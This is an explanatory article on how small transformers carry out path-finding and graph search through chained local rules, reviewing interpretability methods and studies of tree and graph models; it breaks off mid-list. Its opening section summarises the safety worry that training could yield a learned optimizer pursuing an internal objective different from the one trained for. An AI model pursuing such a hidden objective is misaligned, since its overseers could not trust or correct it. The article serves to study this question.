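# Search-like behavior built from chained local rules in transformers

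## Search, local rules and how to read a transformer's computation

Transformers are the neural networks behind AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. Their design includes no search procedure that lists possible steps, compares them and keeps the best. But some trained transformers can find paths through networks of points, combine separate facts or do sums in a single run of the input through the model. Researchers have examined the inside of several of these models and found simple operations, or local rules, that each handle a small piece of the problem. It is still an open question how much such rules can do, and when their combined work counts as search.

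### Why researchers went looking for search

The question came out of AI safety. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) asked whether training could produce a model that is itself an optimizer, meaning a system "internally searching through a search space" of outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective represented inside the system. Training selects a model for its results on one objective, but they worried that the model's internal search might optimize for a different objective that happened to give good results during training.

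Under this definition, a system's good results do not show that it is searching, because only its internal algorithm counts. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle without searching, because its designer already did the search. Hubinger and colleagues thought many models of the time were similarly "simply a network of highly-tuned heuristics", since developers use far more computation to train a model than to run it, and most of the search can happen during training. Tic-tac-toe needs no search, because a player can play perfectly by following a few simple rules. But the list of turns for one long maze can take more space to write down than a general method for solving any maze, so a training process that favors compact solutions might find the general method. Hubinger and colleagues also guessed that a limit on running time would instead favor rules worked out during training. A transformer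 has such a limit because its number of layers is fixed.

The 2019 paper was theoretical, and it acknowledged that "optimizer" had no general and precise definition and that tools for looking inside networks were weak, so it would be hard to tell whether a given model was one. Small models trained on a single clean task made the question easier to study. For example, Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, trained a model with 1.2 million parameters to find paths in trees and then worked out what its parts did. They were asking whether such models reason or only memorize patterns, a related question that also required identifying the model's algorithm.

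### What happens in one forward pass

A transformer receives its input as a sequence of tokens. In ordinary text a token is a word or a piece of one; in many of the small models it is the label of a single point in a graph. The model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and keeps one running vector at each token position. This running vector is the residual stream. Every layer reads from it and adds something to it. For position i and layer ℓ, the update is

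x(i, ℓ) = x(i, ℓ−1) + a(i, ℓ) + m(i, ℓ)

where a is the output of the layer's attention heads and m the output of its feed-forward part. After the last layer the model converts the vector at the final position into a score for every possible next token. One such run through all the layers is a forward pass, and it yields one token.

In each layer, attention heads move information between positions, and the feed-forward part, also called an MLP, transforms the vector at each position separately. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) describes how each head reads the residual streams at the current and earlier positions, selects which to draw on, and writes the result into the current one. To make this selection, the head computes a "query" vector at the current position and a "key" vector at every position it may read. The better a key matches the query,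 the more the head copies from that position.

All the attention heads in a layer read the residual stream as the previous layer left it, so no head can use the output of another head in the same layer. The feed-forward part can use its own layer's attention output, but at each position it can use only the output at that position. If a computation has to fetch something from one position and then use it to decide where to look next, the second fetch can't happen until the next layer.

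A well-known two-layer mechanism is a minimal example of this. Given the sequence A B C A B, the model should predict C, because C followed B last time. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe how a small attention-only transformer does it. A head in the first layer copies each token's identity to the next position, so the position of C also records that B came before it. At the final B, a head in the second layer matches on that record, attends to C and copies it. The second head needs the first head's output, so the two can't be in the same layer.

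A forward pass can therefore perform only a few steps in sequence, though each layer works on all positions at once. A model can partly overcome this limit by writing out a chain of thought (intermediate steps as tokens), because each written token triggers another full pass with the earlier results in the input. Most research on chained local rules concerns what a model can compute in a single pass.

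### A search on five nodes

A graph is a set of points, called nodes, joined by edges. Edges may have a direction, and a path is a series of edges in which each edge starts where the previous one ends. For example, a graph with five nodes might have the edges A→B, A→C, B→D and D→E. This graph is also a tree, with one root, A, and exactly one edge leading into every other node. B and C are the children of A, and C and E are leaves because they have no children. The task is to get from A to E.

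Search here means finding an answer by considering possible steps or solutions and choosing among them according to a goal. One example is finding a path from A to E in a graph with edges A→B, A→C, B→D and D→E. Breadth-first search spreads out from A one edge at a time, reaching B and C in the first round, D in the second and E in the third. If it has recorded which node led to each new one, it can then trace the path A, B, D, E. Depth-first search follows one branch as far as it goes and backs up at a dead end. It might try C, return to A, and then go through B and D to E.

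One can also find the path by working backward from E. The edge into E starts at D, the edge into D starts at B, and the edge into B starts at A, which completes the path. This takes three lookups and never visits C. Working backward in a tree involves no choices, because only one edge leads into each node (some would not call a procedure without choices search, a dispute covered later). In a graph where several edges lead into the same node, working backward involves choices too.

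A third approach is to follow a rule of thumb and go to the neighbor with the most edges. From A, this rule picks B, which has two edges, over C, which has one. This first step is right for three of the four possible goals (B, D and E) and wrong for C, even though the rule doesn't use the goal.

### Exact rules and heuristics

The backward lookup and the edge-counting rule are both local, because each uses only a small piece of the graph. The backward lookup, "find the edge that ends here and move to its start," covers one step and is never wrong in a tree. The edge-counting rule is a heuristic, meaning it is often right but can be wrong. Discussions of what transformers learn often fail to distinguish exact local rules from heuristics, as if every local rule were crude.

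Chains of exact steps and collections of heuristics also fail differently. A chain fails when it is too short, even though every step may be correct. Suppose a model must choose between B and C as the first move from A to E, but has room for only one backward lookup. It correctly finds D, which doesn't help it choose. A second lookup would find B and settle the first move. In a model that relies on heuristics, each heuristic adds to the score of the nodes it favors, and the model picks the node with the highest total. This model fails when the input happens to contain patterns that favor the wrong node. The distance to the goal need not matter, and extra layers would not by themselves correct the total.

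A pure chain should work up to some distance and then break down, while the errors of pure voting should follow the misleading patterns. Real models mix the two. Brinkmann and colleagues found that their six-layer tree model takes exact backward steps, at most one per layer after the first, for a maximum of five. It also uses a fallback heuristic that raises the scores of child nodes that are not leaves. On the five-node tree, this heuristic would prefer B to C and would be wrong only when C is the goal. They call the heuristic a pragmatic way to reduce training error. Because of it, accuracy need not collapse where the chain runs out, so a count of right answers is a poor guide to how the model computes them. To learn that, researchers need to look at the activations, the numbers a model computes on its way to an answer.

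### Four ways to look inside

A **linear probe** is a simple classifier that a researcher trains to read a given fact from a model's activations. In the tree model, each edge appears in the input as two tokens, its start and its end. Brinkmann and colleagues trained probes to identify the whole edge from the activations at the end token alone. The F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1, was 0.11 before the first layer and 1.00 after it, so the first layer had evidently brought the two halves of each edge together. A probe cannot show that later layers use this information. Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024) stress in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* that probing establishes only a correlation. A failed probe is also inconclusive, because a model may store a fact in a form that only a more flexible classifier can recover. *A Survey on the Linear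 Representation Hypothesis* (2026) distinguishes whether information is present from whether a linear classifier can extract it.

In **activation patching**, a researcher replaces an activation with the one from another input to find out what it causes. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give the example of a model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in", saves its activations, then runs the Colosseum prompt with one activation replaced by the saved one. If "Paris" becomes more likely relative to "Rome", that activation carries information about which landmark the prompt names. Because the prompts differ only in the landmark, the test doesn't detect what the model does for any English sentence about a place.

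In a chain, the direction of the swap affects which components a test can find. Putting a working activation into a run with a corrupted input tests whether it is sufficient to restore the behavior, while putting a corrupted activation into a working run tests whether the original was necessary. A backward lookup needs both the node reached so far and the stored edges, so restoring one does nothing while the other is still corrupted. Heimersheim and Nanda compare this kind of dependence to an AND gate, where only the necessity test finds all the parts. Redundant components behave like an OR gate. Corrupting one changes nothing because another still delivers the answer, so the sufficiency test works better there. A researcher who runs only one of the tests can therefore miss links in a chain or rules that work side by side. The results of either test apply only to the kinds of prompts in the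 experiment.

Researchers usually patch one component at a time, which can miss interactions between components. If one head feeds another, changing the first may change the measured effect of the second. In *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026) estimated how visible a predicted interaction between two components would be in 185 runs across three language models. In 171 of those runs, it was more than ten times as visible, in mean square, when they patched both components together. The interaction can also be small. On one well-studied connection in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, changing the upstream head altered the downstream head's effect by only 2.62% of its typical size in the median run. Kadu and colleagues treat that result as exploratory.

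**Ablation** switches a component off or scrambles it to see how the model's behavior changes. It can show that a behavior depends on the component, but not what the component computes. If the component's activation is replaced with zeros, the damage may come from giving the rest of the model an input unlike any it received in training, rather than from the missing information. Replacing the activation with its average can cause the same problem. Rai and colleagues point out that if a component's activations lie on a circle, their mean sits at the center, where there are no real activations. Using the activation from another real input avoids this. Ablation can also understate a component's contribution. Heimersheim and Nanda describe backup heads that take over when a researcher disables the usual one, and cite a measurement in which the backup compensated for about 70% of the lost contribution.

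**Causal scrubbing.** The fourth method tests an entire explanation at once. *Causal Scrubbing* (2022), from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, requires the researcher to state which part of the model represents which intermediate quantity. The procedure then replaces activations with ones from other inputs wherever the explanation implies that this should not hurt performance. For example, if a head supposedly delivers the node two edges above the goal, its output from a different tree with the same node in that position should work equally well. Parts that the explanation treats as irrelevant receive activations from random inputs. The resulting score measures how much of the model's performance survives. In the version that Brinkmann and colleagues used, 0 corresponds to random guessing and 1 to the intact model.

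This is the most demanding of the four tests, and simple explanations often do badly on it. Redwood Research applied it to the two-head mechanism for repeated sequences in a two-layer model trained on ordinary text. A simple account, close to the one given above for A B C A B, recovered 35% of the performance. A revised account, which let the second head compare three consecutive tokens and included several more pathways, recovered 86%. Even a high score doesn't guarantee that an explanation is correct. If two features always occur together in the data, scrubbing cannot show which of them the model tracks, and an explanation that leaves out an important component can pass. In later comments, the team behind the method admitted to being "pretty confused" about how to interpret the scores and doubted that anyone had ever produced a very faithful explanation of a model larger than a toy. Much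 of the detailed evidence on chained rules comes from toy models.

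## Finding a path in a tree by working back from the goal

Brinkmann and colleagues trained a transformer that, given a tree, writes out the path from the root to a chosen leaf. It is one of the most closely examined cases of a transformer chaining an exact local rule. When the root is too far from the leaf for the model to reach by backward steps alone, the model also uses partial paths that it builds at other positions in the prompt.

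### The task and its hardest step

Every problem is a binary tree, meaning that no node has more than two children. The tree has 16 nodes, numbered 0 to 15, and 15 edges. The prompt lists the edges in random order, followed by the goal, which is always a leaf, and the root. In one of the paper's examples, the root is 10, the goal is 9, and the correct output is 3, 1, 15, 9. Each problem has only one right answer because only one path connects any two nodes in a tree.

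The model has six layers with a single attention head in each. Brinkmann and colleagues trained it on 150,000 random trees, which took less than a day on one graphics card. On 15,000 trees that were not in the training data, its accuracy was 99.7%. They put the number of possible trees at 16! times the 15th Catalan number, where the nth Catalan number is

C(n) = (2n)! / ((n+1)! n!)

This comes to about 2 × 10²⁰ trees, so the model could not have done this well by memorizing.

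The model writes one node per forward pass, and the first node is usually the hardest. If the root has two children, only one leads to the goal, and the edges around the root don't show which. To choose correctly, the model has to trace the path between the goal and one of those children, which is almost the entire route. It has to do this in a single pass because the task doesn't let it write intermediate steps. Later nodes are easier because the goal is one edge closer each time.

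The task is difficult because the model must write the path from the root down to the leaf. Writing it from the leaf up to the root would take only one lookup per node, since each node has at most one parent. Maltoni and Ferrara (2025), in *Deductive Logic in Language Models*, tested both directions with a small two-layer model that had no feed-forward parts. It reached 99.7% accuracy after two passes through the training data when writing from leaf to root, but only 54% after 50 passes when writing from root to leaf.

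*Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proves that a one-layer transformer with one head can learn to write the path from goal to root, and that with two heads it can learn to write that path and then reverse it. In the two-head model, one head finds the next node, while the other tracks whether the model is going up the tree or coming back down and triggers the switch at the root. The proof makes the task easier by supplying each edge as a single vector that already contains both of its ends. Still, it shows that a very shallow model can do the task if it can write the backward path first. The six-layer model can't write out that path, so it has to work backward inside its layers.

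### Climbing one edge per layer

The single head in layer 1 does different things at different positions. In the edge list, it copies the start of each edge to the position of that edge's end. The probes described earlier detected this joining step. The join has to happen at the end token because attention can't reach later positions. When Brinkmann and colleagues looked for the whole edge at the start token, their probe scored an F1 of only 0.19, even after layer 1.

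The same head copies the goal to the last position in the sequence. The token there is the root at first, and later it is whichever path node the model has just written. A probe for the goal at these positions scored 0.03 before layer 1 and 1.00 after it. The model can now start climbing from the goal, because the goal is stored at the last position and each edge is stored at a single position where a later head can look it up.

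The heads that climb the tree are called deduction heads. Given a node, a deduction head finds the edge that ends there and copies the node where that edge starts. In the notation used above for the repeated-sequence mechanism, if A B appeared earlier in the prompt, a deduction head uses B to retrieve A, whereas the repeated-sequence mechanism uses A to retrieve B.

In layer 2, the last position produces a query for the goal. One edge in the list ends at the goal, so the key for that edge's end matches the query. The head attends to that position and copies the start of the edge, which layer 1 stored there, so the last position now contains the goal's parent. Layer 3 repeats this with the parent to find the grandparent. In general, the head in layer ℓ writes the node ℓ−1 edges above the goal.

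Layer 1 does the preparation, so a model with L layers can climb at most L−1 edges this way. The climb ends earlier if the chain reaches the root. For example, if the root is four edges above the goal, the chain reaches it in layer 5, and the head in layer 6 no longer acts as a deduction head.

Some of this is visible directly in the model's weights. Brinkmann and colleagues multiplied the weight matrices of the layer 1 head with the vectors that encode position, and showed that the position of each edge's end matches most strongly with the position just before it. A similar calculation showed that a layer 2 head matches the goal with the edge end of the same name. After layer 2, the feed-forward parts between the heads make such calculations intractable, so the evidence for deduction heads in the higher layers comes from experiments that change the model's activations.

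### Register tokens and subgoals

A path in a 16-node tree can be much longer than five edges, up to 15 if all the nodes form a single line. Each layer works on every position at once, so for long paths the model has other positions climb from other nodes while the last position climbs from the goal.

Brinkmann and colleagues call these positions register tokens, because they serve as working memory. Some are punctuation marks, such as the commas between edges, which carry no information the task needs. Others are the start tokens of edges, which the model can reuse because layer 1 has already copied their content elsewhere. In layer 1, each register token receives a node from the edge list as its subgoal. The deduction heads in the following layers then climb the tree from this subgoal just as they do from the goal.

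The register tokens come before the goal in the prompt, so the goal can't affect them. Each one usually starts from the same node, such as node 6 for the token at position 36. A register token starts from a different node in two cases: when its usual node has not yet appeared in the edge list, and when that node is a leaf and so never appears as the start of an edge. The weights of the layer 1 head partly explain which node each token usually starts from, since the vector for each register position matches some node labels better than others.

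The node numbers are random, so a fixed preference for starting from node 6 amounts to starting from a random place. Node 6 might be next to the root in one tree and at the bottom of another. Many of these climbs will be of no use for the goal that follows, but they add little computation because the layers process those positions anyway. The model has too few sequential steps, and it makes up for some of the missing ones with parallel steps.

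In the last two layers, the model merges the partial paths. If the path at the last position overlaps with the path at a register token, the last position copies the register token's path and so moves up several edges at once. In the paper's example, the last position holds B→C→G, where G is the goal, and a register token holds A→E→B. Both paths contain B, so merging them gives A→E→B→C→G. Other small transformers merge whole sets of reachable nodes rather than single paths, as the next section describes.

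### A goal seven edges away

In a made-up example, a tree has root A and goal H, and the path between them is A→B→C→D→E→F→G→H, which has seven edges. The root has a second child, I, and the remaining seven nodes are below I. The model has to choose between B and I.

Climbing only from the goal would not determine the choice, because five steps up from H lead to C, one step short of B. The model therefore also needs a register token that started climbing from a useful node. Suppose the vertical bar at the end of the edge list is such a token and its subgoal is E. According to the account above, the two positions then contain the following nodes.

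| After layer | Last position | Register token |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | H | E |
| 2 | H, G | E, D |
| 3 | H, G, F | E, D, C |
| 4 | H, G, F, E | E, D, C, B |
| 5 and 6 | H, G, F, E, D, C, B | – |

After layer 4, the last position and the register token both contain E, so the last position can copy D, C and B from the register token. B is a child of the root, so it is the next node, and the model outputs it.

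On long paths, the climbing account explains only the heads in the first four layers. Layers 5 and 6 would have found D and C if they had kept climbing, but they collect results from other positions instead. The chain at the last position is therefore shorter on long paths than on short ones, covering three edges instead of five.

The model runs again to predict the next node, with B as the last token. The goal is now six edges away, but B has only one child, so the next node must be C. Once the model has written C, the goal is five edges away and the plain climb can cover the remaining distance. The register token's contents stay the same throughout because it can't attend to later tokens.

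The example works because the register token happened to start from a useful subgoal. If it had started from a node below I, its path would never have met the path from H. Several register tokens that tend to start from different subgoals make a useful one more likely but don't guarantee it.

### The rule that avoids leaves

When neither climbing nor merging settles the next step, the model falls back on the heuristic mentioned earlier, which favors children of the current node that are not leaves. The heads in layers 5 and 6 carry it out. They attend to the end token of every edge except those that start at the current node. Their output then has three effects on the scores of possible next nodes:

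- Each edge they attend to lowers the score of the node where it ends.
- Each edge they attend to raises the score of the node where it starts.
- Each node already on the path lowers its own score.

Together, these effects pick out a sensible group of candidates. A leaf elsewhere in the tree only gets a lower score, because an edge ends there and none starts there. For a node in the middle of the tree, the increase and decrease roughly cancel out. A child of the current node gets no decrease, because the heads skip the edge that leads to it, and it gets an increase if it has children of its own. The penalty on nodes already on the path keeps the model from going back.

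In the tree with goal H, the rule favors nodes B and I over the other 13 nodes but doesn't determine which of the two to choose. If node I were a leaf, the rule alone would be enough to find B.

The rule of avoiding leaves can mislead the model only at the last step of a path. If the goal is two or more edges away, the correct next node has at least one child, so it can't be a leaf. If the goal is a child of the current node, avoiding leaves is a mistake, but the exact backward chain then needs only one lookup to find the right answer, so the two methods complement each other.

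The shape of the trees also helps the model on long paths. Brinkmann and colleagues point out that long paths in their data have fewer side branches because they use up most of the 16 nodes, which makes the rule especially effective on them. The model's high accuracy on the longest paths is therefore not evidence of a 15-step chain.

Brinkmann and colleagues trained probes to read the information this rule uses, which is the current node's children and which nodes are leaves, from the last position. On a scale where 100 is perfect, both probes scored 0 after layer 4. After layer 5 they scored 47.88 for children and 49.71 for leaves, and after layer 6 they scored 98.20 and 95.76. This fits the idea that the last two layers apply the rule.

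### Evidence from changing the activations

The strongest evidence for the climb comes from causal scrubbing. For the head in layer ℓ, Brinkmann and colleagues swapped in its output from another tree with the same node ℓ−1 edges above the goal. They tested one head at a time and computed

score = (L_scrubbed − L_random) / (L_model − L_random)

where L is the loss, a measure of how wrong the predictions are. L_model is the loss of the intact model, L_scrubbed the loss after the swap, and L_random the loss of a model that gives every node the same score.

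For paths of up to five edges, the swaps preserved close to 100% of the performance. The two trees may differ in everything except that one node, so the heads evidently carry little else that matters for the answer. On longer paths, swapping the output of the heads in layers 1 to 4 still mostly preserved performance. Swapping the output of the heads in layers 5 and 6 made the model confidently wrong, which can score worse than random guessing and fall below zero, so those two heads evidently do more than climb the tree.

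A follow-up experiment repeated the swaps but preserved what the heads in layers 5 and 6 contribute from the edge-end and register positions. The model then kept most of its performance at all path lengths, so whatever it needs for long paths must come through those preserved connections. The experiment didn't test what the connections carry, because it never disturbed them.

Brinkmann and colleagues ran two further experiments on the register tokens. To test whether these tokens contain partial paths, they first needed to know which path to expect at each one. Each attention head in this model put nearly all its weight on a single token, so they could use the attention pattern to identify which node the head had copied. They then trained a linear probe to recover the expected path from the activations after layer 4. The probe reached an F1 score of 92.82 out of 100 on 8,000 test examples.

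To test whether the model uses these paths, they also replaced the activations at the register tokens with ones from another tree. They did this after layer 4, at points where the current node has more than one child. The replacement had no effect when the goal was up to four edges away and very little at five, but it changed the scores markedly beyond that. These larger changes begin where the goal is too far away for the plain climb to reach, which is strong evidence that the model relies on the register tokens for longer distances and not for shorter ones. The results also indicated that other factors contribute to the predictions on long paths, and the leaf-avoiding rule is one of them.

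The register tokens that matter differ from example to example. To identify them, Brinkmann and colleagues blocked the last position from attending to particular register tokens in the last two layers. In the examples the paper shows, the important ones are at position 36 or later, close to the end of the edge list. This is to be expected, because a token near the end can attend to most of the edges and has room to climb further up the tree.

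As a final check, they cut the model off after each layer and trained a linear map to predict the next node from the activations at that point. They drew these predictions on trees with paths of 5, 8, 10 and 13 edges. The drawings are useful for intuition, but like probe results, they are weaker evidence than the swaps.

### Replication and the order of learning

Maltoni and Ferrara repeated the experiment with the original code and data. They found that the code counted correct tokens, whereas the original paper describes accuracy as the share of completely correct paths. Counting tokens is more lenient because a path with one wrong node still gets partial credit. Their own model reached 99.9% even when only completely correct paths counted.

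They also found a flaw in the training trees. The code built the path to the goal, then attached the other nodes in numerical order, so any child whose parent was off that path had a higher number than its parent. A model could use this to tell the correct path from the rest without following any edges. Maltoni and Ferrara removed the flaw and still found the same backward climb, with register tokens and merging on long paths.

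The replication's third change was to use a single token for each node. The original prompts had two, one for when the node starts an edge and one for when it ends an edge. This helps the deduction head, which then has to match only one of the two kinds. The model learned the task just as well with a single token per node.

The replication supports the overall account but adds less to the causal evidence, because Maltoni and Ferrara studied attention patterns and decoded activations without altering them. The main causal evidence still comes from the original experiments. Maltoni and Ferrara also say that how the model merges partial paths is not yet fully understood. Probes and patching show that these paths exist and matter, but nobody has worked out how a head detects that two of them overlap.

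The replication adds an account of how the model learns to climb. After one pass through the training data, the model was much better at nodes close to the goal than at nodes far from it, and it solved only some of the examples with one or very few steps. By the tenth pass, these differences had mostly evened out. Maltoni and Ferrara compare this to a curriculum. Predicting the last nodes of every path is easy because it needs only a short climb, and the model can build on this ability once it has learned it.

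Paths of intermediate length were the hardest after two passes. As with the fallback rule, this is probably because the longest paths leave few nodes for side branches and so involve fewer choices.

The model needed to write out the path to learn this. In another version of the task, one edge was removed, either on the true path or on another branch, and the model had to say only whether the leaf was still reachable from the root. A six-layer model could in principle use the same backward climb here. On the flawed trees it reached 80 to 90% accuracy, apparently by exploiting the numbering. After Maltoni and Ferrara removed the flaw, accuracy stayed at around 50 to 60%, close to guessing. A single yes-or-no answer gives training no easy cases to start from, and the model did not learn the chain despite having enough layers for it.

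Similar strategies have appeared in networks trained on other tasks. *From Memories to Maps* (2025) describes a transformer that finds rewards in tree-shaped mazes. The transformer marks the tokens on the path to the reward and appears to combine partial results across token positions before it has to choose where to go. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) describes a recurrent network that plays the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. Unlike a transformer, this network can reuse the same layers many times. It extends one path forward from a box and another backward from the target until they connect. Both networks combine partial paths that started in different places, though their circuits differ from the tree model's.

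### How far the account reaches

Almost all of the detailed analysis concerns one trained model. The team also trained several others of the same size, whose attention patterns suggested something like register tokens, though not in exactly the same form. The main model is unusually easy to interpret because it has one head per layer, so each layer can do only one kind of lookup at a given position, and the attention pattern shows which one. A model with more heads could split the computation across them in ways that are much harder to follow.

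The model trained on edge lists in random order, but Brinkmann and colleagues analyzed it only on lists in backward order, which start with the leaves and end at the root. Their early observations suggested that other orders lead to similar mechanisms with small differences, such as different register tokens.

The order of the edges matters because tokens can attend only to what comes before them. When a list starts at the root, every edge appears after the edges above it, so the end token of each edge can look up its own ancestors. The team found that the model climbs from all 15 of these positions. In a backward list, the edges above a node come later, so most tokens in the list can't do this, and register tokens near the end do it instead. Which positions do the climbing therefore depends partly on how the prompt is arranged.

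The largest gap is that the interpretation covers trees but not other graphs. The team also trained models with six layers and four heads per layer to find paths in directed graphs, where a node can have several incoming edges. These models learned the task but had too many interacting parts for the team to interpret by hand.

It is unclear how much of the tree mechanism would carry over to other graphs, because a deduction head relies on there being exactly one edge to find. Most theoretical work on path-finding has dealt with trees, and Ma and Sojoudi (2026) argue in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* that trees largely remove the need for genuine search. A directed graph can have cycles and dead ends, so a method that explores one branch at a time has to remember where it has been and be able to turn back. The tree model shows that a transformer can learn to chain an exact lookup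 over several layers, but not that it can handle competing routes in the same way.

### Sharing the layers with other tasks

A model that only finds paths in trees can use all of its layers for that, but a language model also uses its layers for many other tasks. One reader of the work asked how a language model would divide its layers between them.

The chain might get shorter as other tasks take up more of the model's capacity. The model would first fail on goals five edges away while still solving those four edges away almost perfectly, then fail on those at four, and so on. Alternatively, the model might use the same layers for several tasks. The chain would then keep its length, but each step would become less reliable.

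A model that performs many tasks also has to identify which one the prompt requires. If it uses its first few layers for this, it has fewer left for climbing. It could instead start climbing immediately and discard the result if the prompt needs something else, or run the climb alongside its other computations and select the right answer at the end. If large models start climbing before they have identified the task, anyone looking for these chains would need to look for the first steps in very early layers.

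Research on larger models has begun to address whether they use more of their layers on problems with more steps. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) reports that, in the models it examined, the depth of computation did not depend on how many hops a problem had. A hop is one fact or relation that the model has to combine with others.

Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) found more mixed results in *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?*, which tested models on stories about family relationships. The model has to combine several relations to work out how two people are related. Some of the larger pretrained models needed fewer layers to reach a plausible answer on easier problems. The pretrained models also generally used more layers to combine information across tokens as the chain of relations grew. The researchers describe this evidence as limited.

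The effect was clearer after further training on the family task, and stronger still when that training did not preserve the model's general language abilities. This is consistent with other tasks competing with the chain for layers. But Curth and colleagues measured how many layers a model uses, not the longest chain it can complete, so their results don't show whether competition shortens a chain or makes its steps less reliable.

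## Graph search by growing sets of reachable points

In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on directed acyclic graphs, in which no path returns to a node it has left but, unlike in a tree, several edges can lead into the same node. Some of the models learned to merge sets of reachable nodes, a method whose range can double with each layer. The larger the graphs were, the less often models learned this method.

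### The task and how to measure its difficulty

The prompt lists a graph's edges in random order, followed by a start node and a goal node. The model has to name only the next node on a path from start to goal. In one of the paper's examples, the edges are 4→1, 8→3, 3→6, 8→4 and 2→3. The start is 8 and the goal is 6. The answer is 3, because 8's other neighbor, 4, leads only to a dead end at 1.

The same task can be written as a logic problem, in which each edge is a sentence such as "If Alice is a mammal, then Alice has fur" and a path is a proof. Saparov and colleagues repeated some of their training with sentences like this, and the models behaved much as they had with numbered nodes.

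Distance to the goal is a poor measure of difficulty here, because a goal may be far away along a route with no serious alternatives. Saparov and colleagues instead use the lookahead, L, which they define as

L = min(|P|, max |Sᵢ|)

where P is the path from start to goal, the Sᵢ are the other paths from the start that share no further nodes with P, and the bars denote length. In the example both branches have two edges, so the lookahead is 2. The formula takes the minimum because a model can settle the choice either by finding the goal or by running out the alternatives. If the goal is ten edges away but every rival branch ends after one edge, the lookahead is 1. Rameshkumar, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't*, describe it as the number of rounds of breadth-first search needed before the next node is certain.

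The main model has six layers, one attention head per layer and a hidden size of 16. It follows GPT-2's design but omits the causal mask, which restricts each position to attending only to earlier positions. Every position can therefore attend to the whole edge list, unlike in the tree model. The model was trained on 883 million graphs of up to 41 nodes, generated during training.

### Random graphs, stars and balanced graphs

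Saparov and colleagues compared three ways of generating the training graphs. The "naive" method puts the nodes in a line and gives each node one to four parents, chosen at random from the nodes before it. Most graphs made this way have a lookahead of 1 or 2, and larger values become exponentially rarer. In a sample of ten million 41-node graphs, almost none had a lookahead above 6. Large lookaheads are rare because they require two long routes from the start that never meet, and random edges tend to create shortcuts and join routes.

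This affects benchmarks too. Rameshkumar and colleagues examined the hard category of NLGraph, a test of graph reasoning for language models. Its random graphs have at least 26 nodes, but the average lookahead is at most about 1.8.

The "star" method puts the start in the center, with chains of equal length radiating from it and the goal at the end of one of them. The number of chains and their length vary from example to example. (Training on stars of one fixed depth leads to different problems, which a later section covers.)

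The "balanced" method builds each graph around a chosen lookahead L, with every value from 1 to 20 equally common. It lays a chain of L edges from start to goal and adds one or more rival chains from the start, each with L or L+1 edges. At this point edge counts still reveal the start, because it has no incoming edges and every other node has exactly one. The generator therefore adds a chain leading into the start, as well as extra nodes with up to three parents and up to three children. The extra nodes attach preferentially to nodes that already have many edges, which creates a few highly connected nodes and makes edge counts a less useful clue. Finally, the generator shuffles the labels to prevent the kind of numbering flaw that Maltoni and Ferrara found in the tree data.

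The table gives the share of correct answers on graphs the models had not seen.

| Training graphs | Naive test | Star test | L = 4 | L = 5 | L = 12 | L = 16 | L = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 0.99 | 0.81 | 0.93 | 0.26 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| Star | 0.65 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Balanced, L up to 20 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| Balanced, L up to 12 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.49 |

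The first model scores as well as the third on naive graphs but fails at a lookahead of 5, because its training data included too few graphs with that lookahead. The star model handles long chains well but gets a third of the ordinary random graphs wrong. Only the model trained on the full balanced set does well on everything, with no score below 0.96.

The last row shows how the model scored on problems longer than those in its training data. After training on lookaheads up to 12, it scored 0.99 at 13, 0.96 at 14, 0.84 at 15, 0.67 at 16, and 0.53 at 17. Two chains of length 17 nearly fill a 41-node graph, so 0.53 is about what guessing between two branches would give.

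### Doubling the distance with each merge

Saparov and colleagues proposed that the model keeps a set of nodes at each node's position in the prompt. In the forward version of the algorithm, the set contains nodes reachable from that node. In each layer, the attention head at a position attends to a node at the edge of its current set and copies in that node's set, so the position then holds the union of the two.

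In a chain of eight nodes, A→B→C→D→E→F→G→H, layer 1 reads the edges, so each position holds its own node and the next one. Layers 2 to 4 then do one merge each.

| Position | After layer 1 | After layer 2 | After layer 3 | After layer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A, B | A to C | A to E | A to H |
| C | C, D | C to E | C to G | C to H |
| E | E, F | E to G | E to H | E to H |

In a chain of seven edges from A to H, position A copies from B in layer 2, when B's set holds B and C. In layer 3 it copies from C, whose set now reaches E, and in layer 4 it copies from E, whose set reaches H. The set at A grows from covering one edge to two, then four, then all seven. The last merge could have covered eight edges if the chain had been longer. A deduction head would need seven lookups to cover the same distance.

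The doubling works because every position extends its set at the same time. When A's set is merged with E's, E's set already contains a long stretch of path starting at E. Merging is the basic step in every layer here, whereas the tree model merged only in its last two layers. Once the sets are large enough, the model can simply choose a child of the start whose set contains the goal as the next node.

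The algorithm also works in reverse, with each position storing the nodes that lead to it. The model trained on the full balanced set appears to do this. Saparov and colleagues analyzed 100 graphs with a lookahead of 9 and recorded where each node on the correct path copied from. Nodes mostly copied from the node one step earlier in layers 1 and 2, two steps earlier in layer 3 and four steps earlier in layer 4, which is consistent with doubling. The model trained on lookaheads up to 12 mixed the two directions, with layers 1 and 4 working mostly backward and layers 2 and 3 mostly forward. The team suspects that the direction depends on the random starting weights.

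### Rebuilding the computation for each input

To test their proposal, Saparov and colleagues developed a method to reconstruct how a model processed a particular graph. They examined individual attention operations, each of which copies information from one position to another in one layer.

1. They run the model normally and record its activations.
2. In the last layer, they set each attention weight at the final position first to zero and then to a large value. If either change lowers the score of the model's answer by more than a set amount, the operation counts as important.
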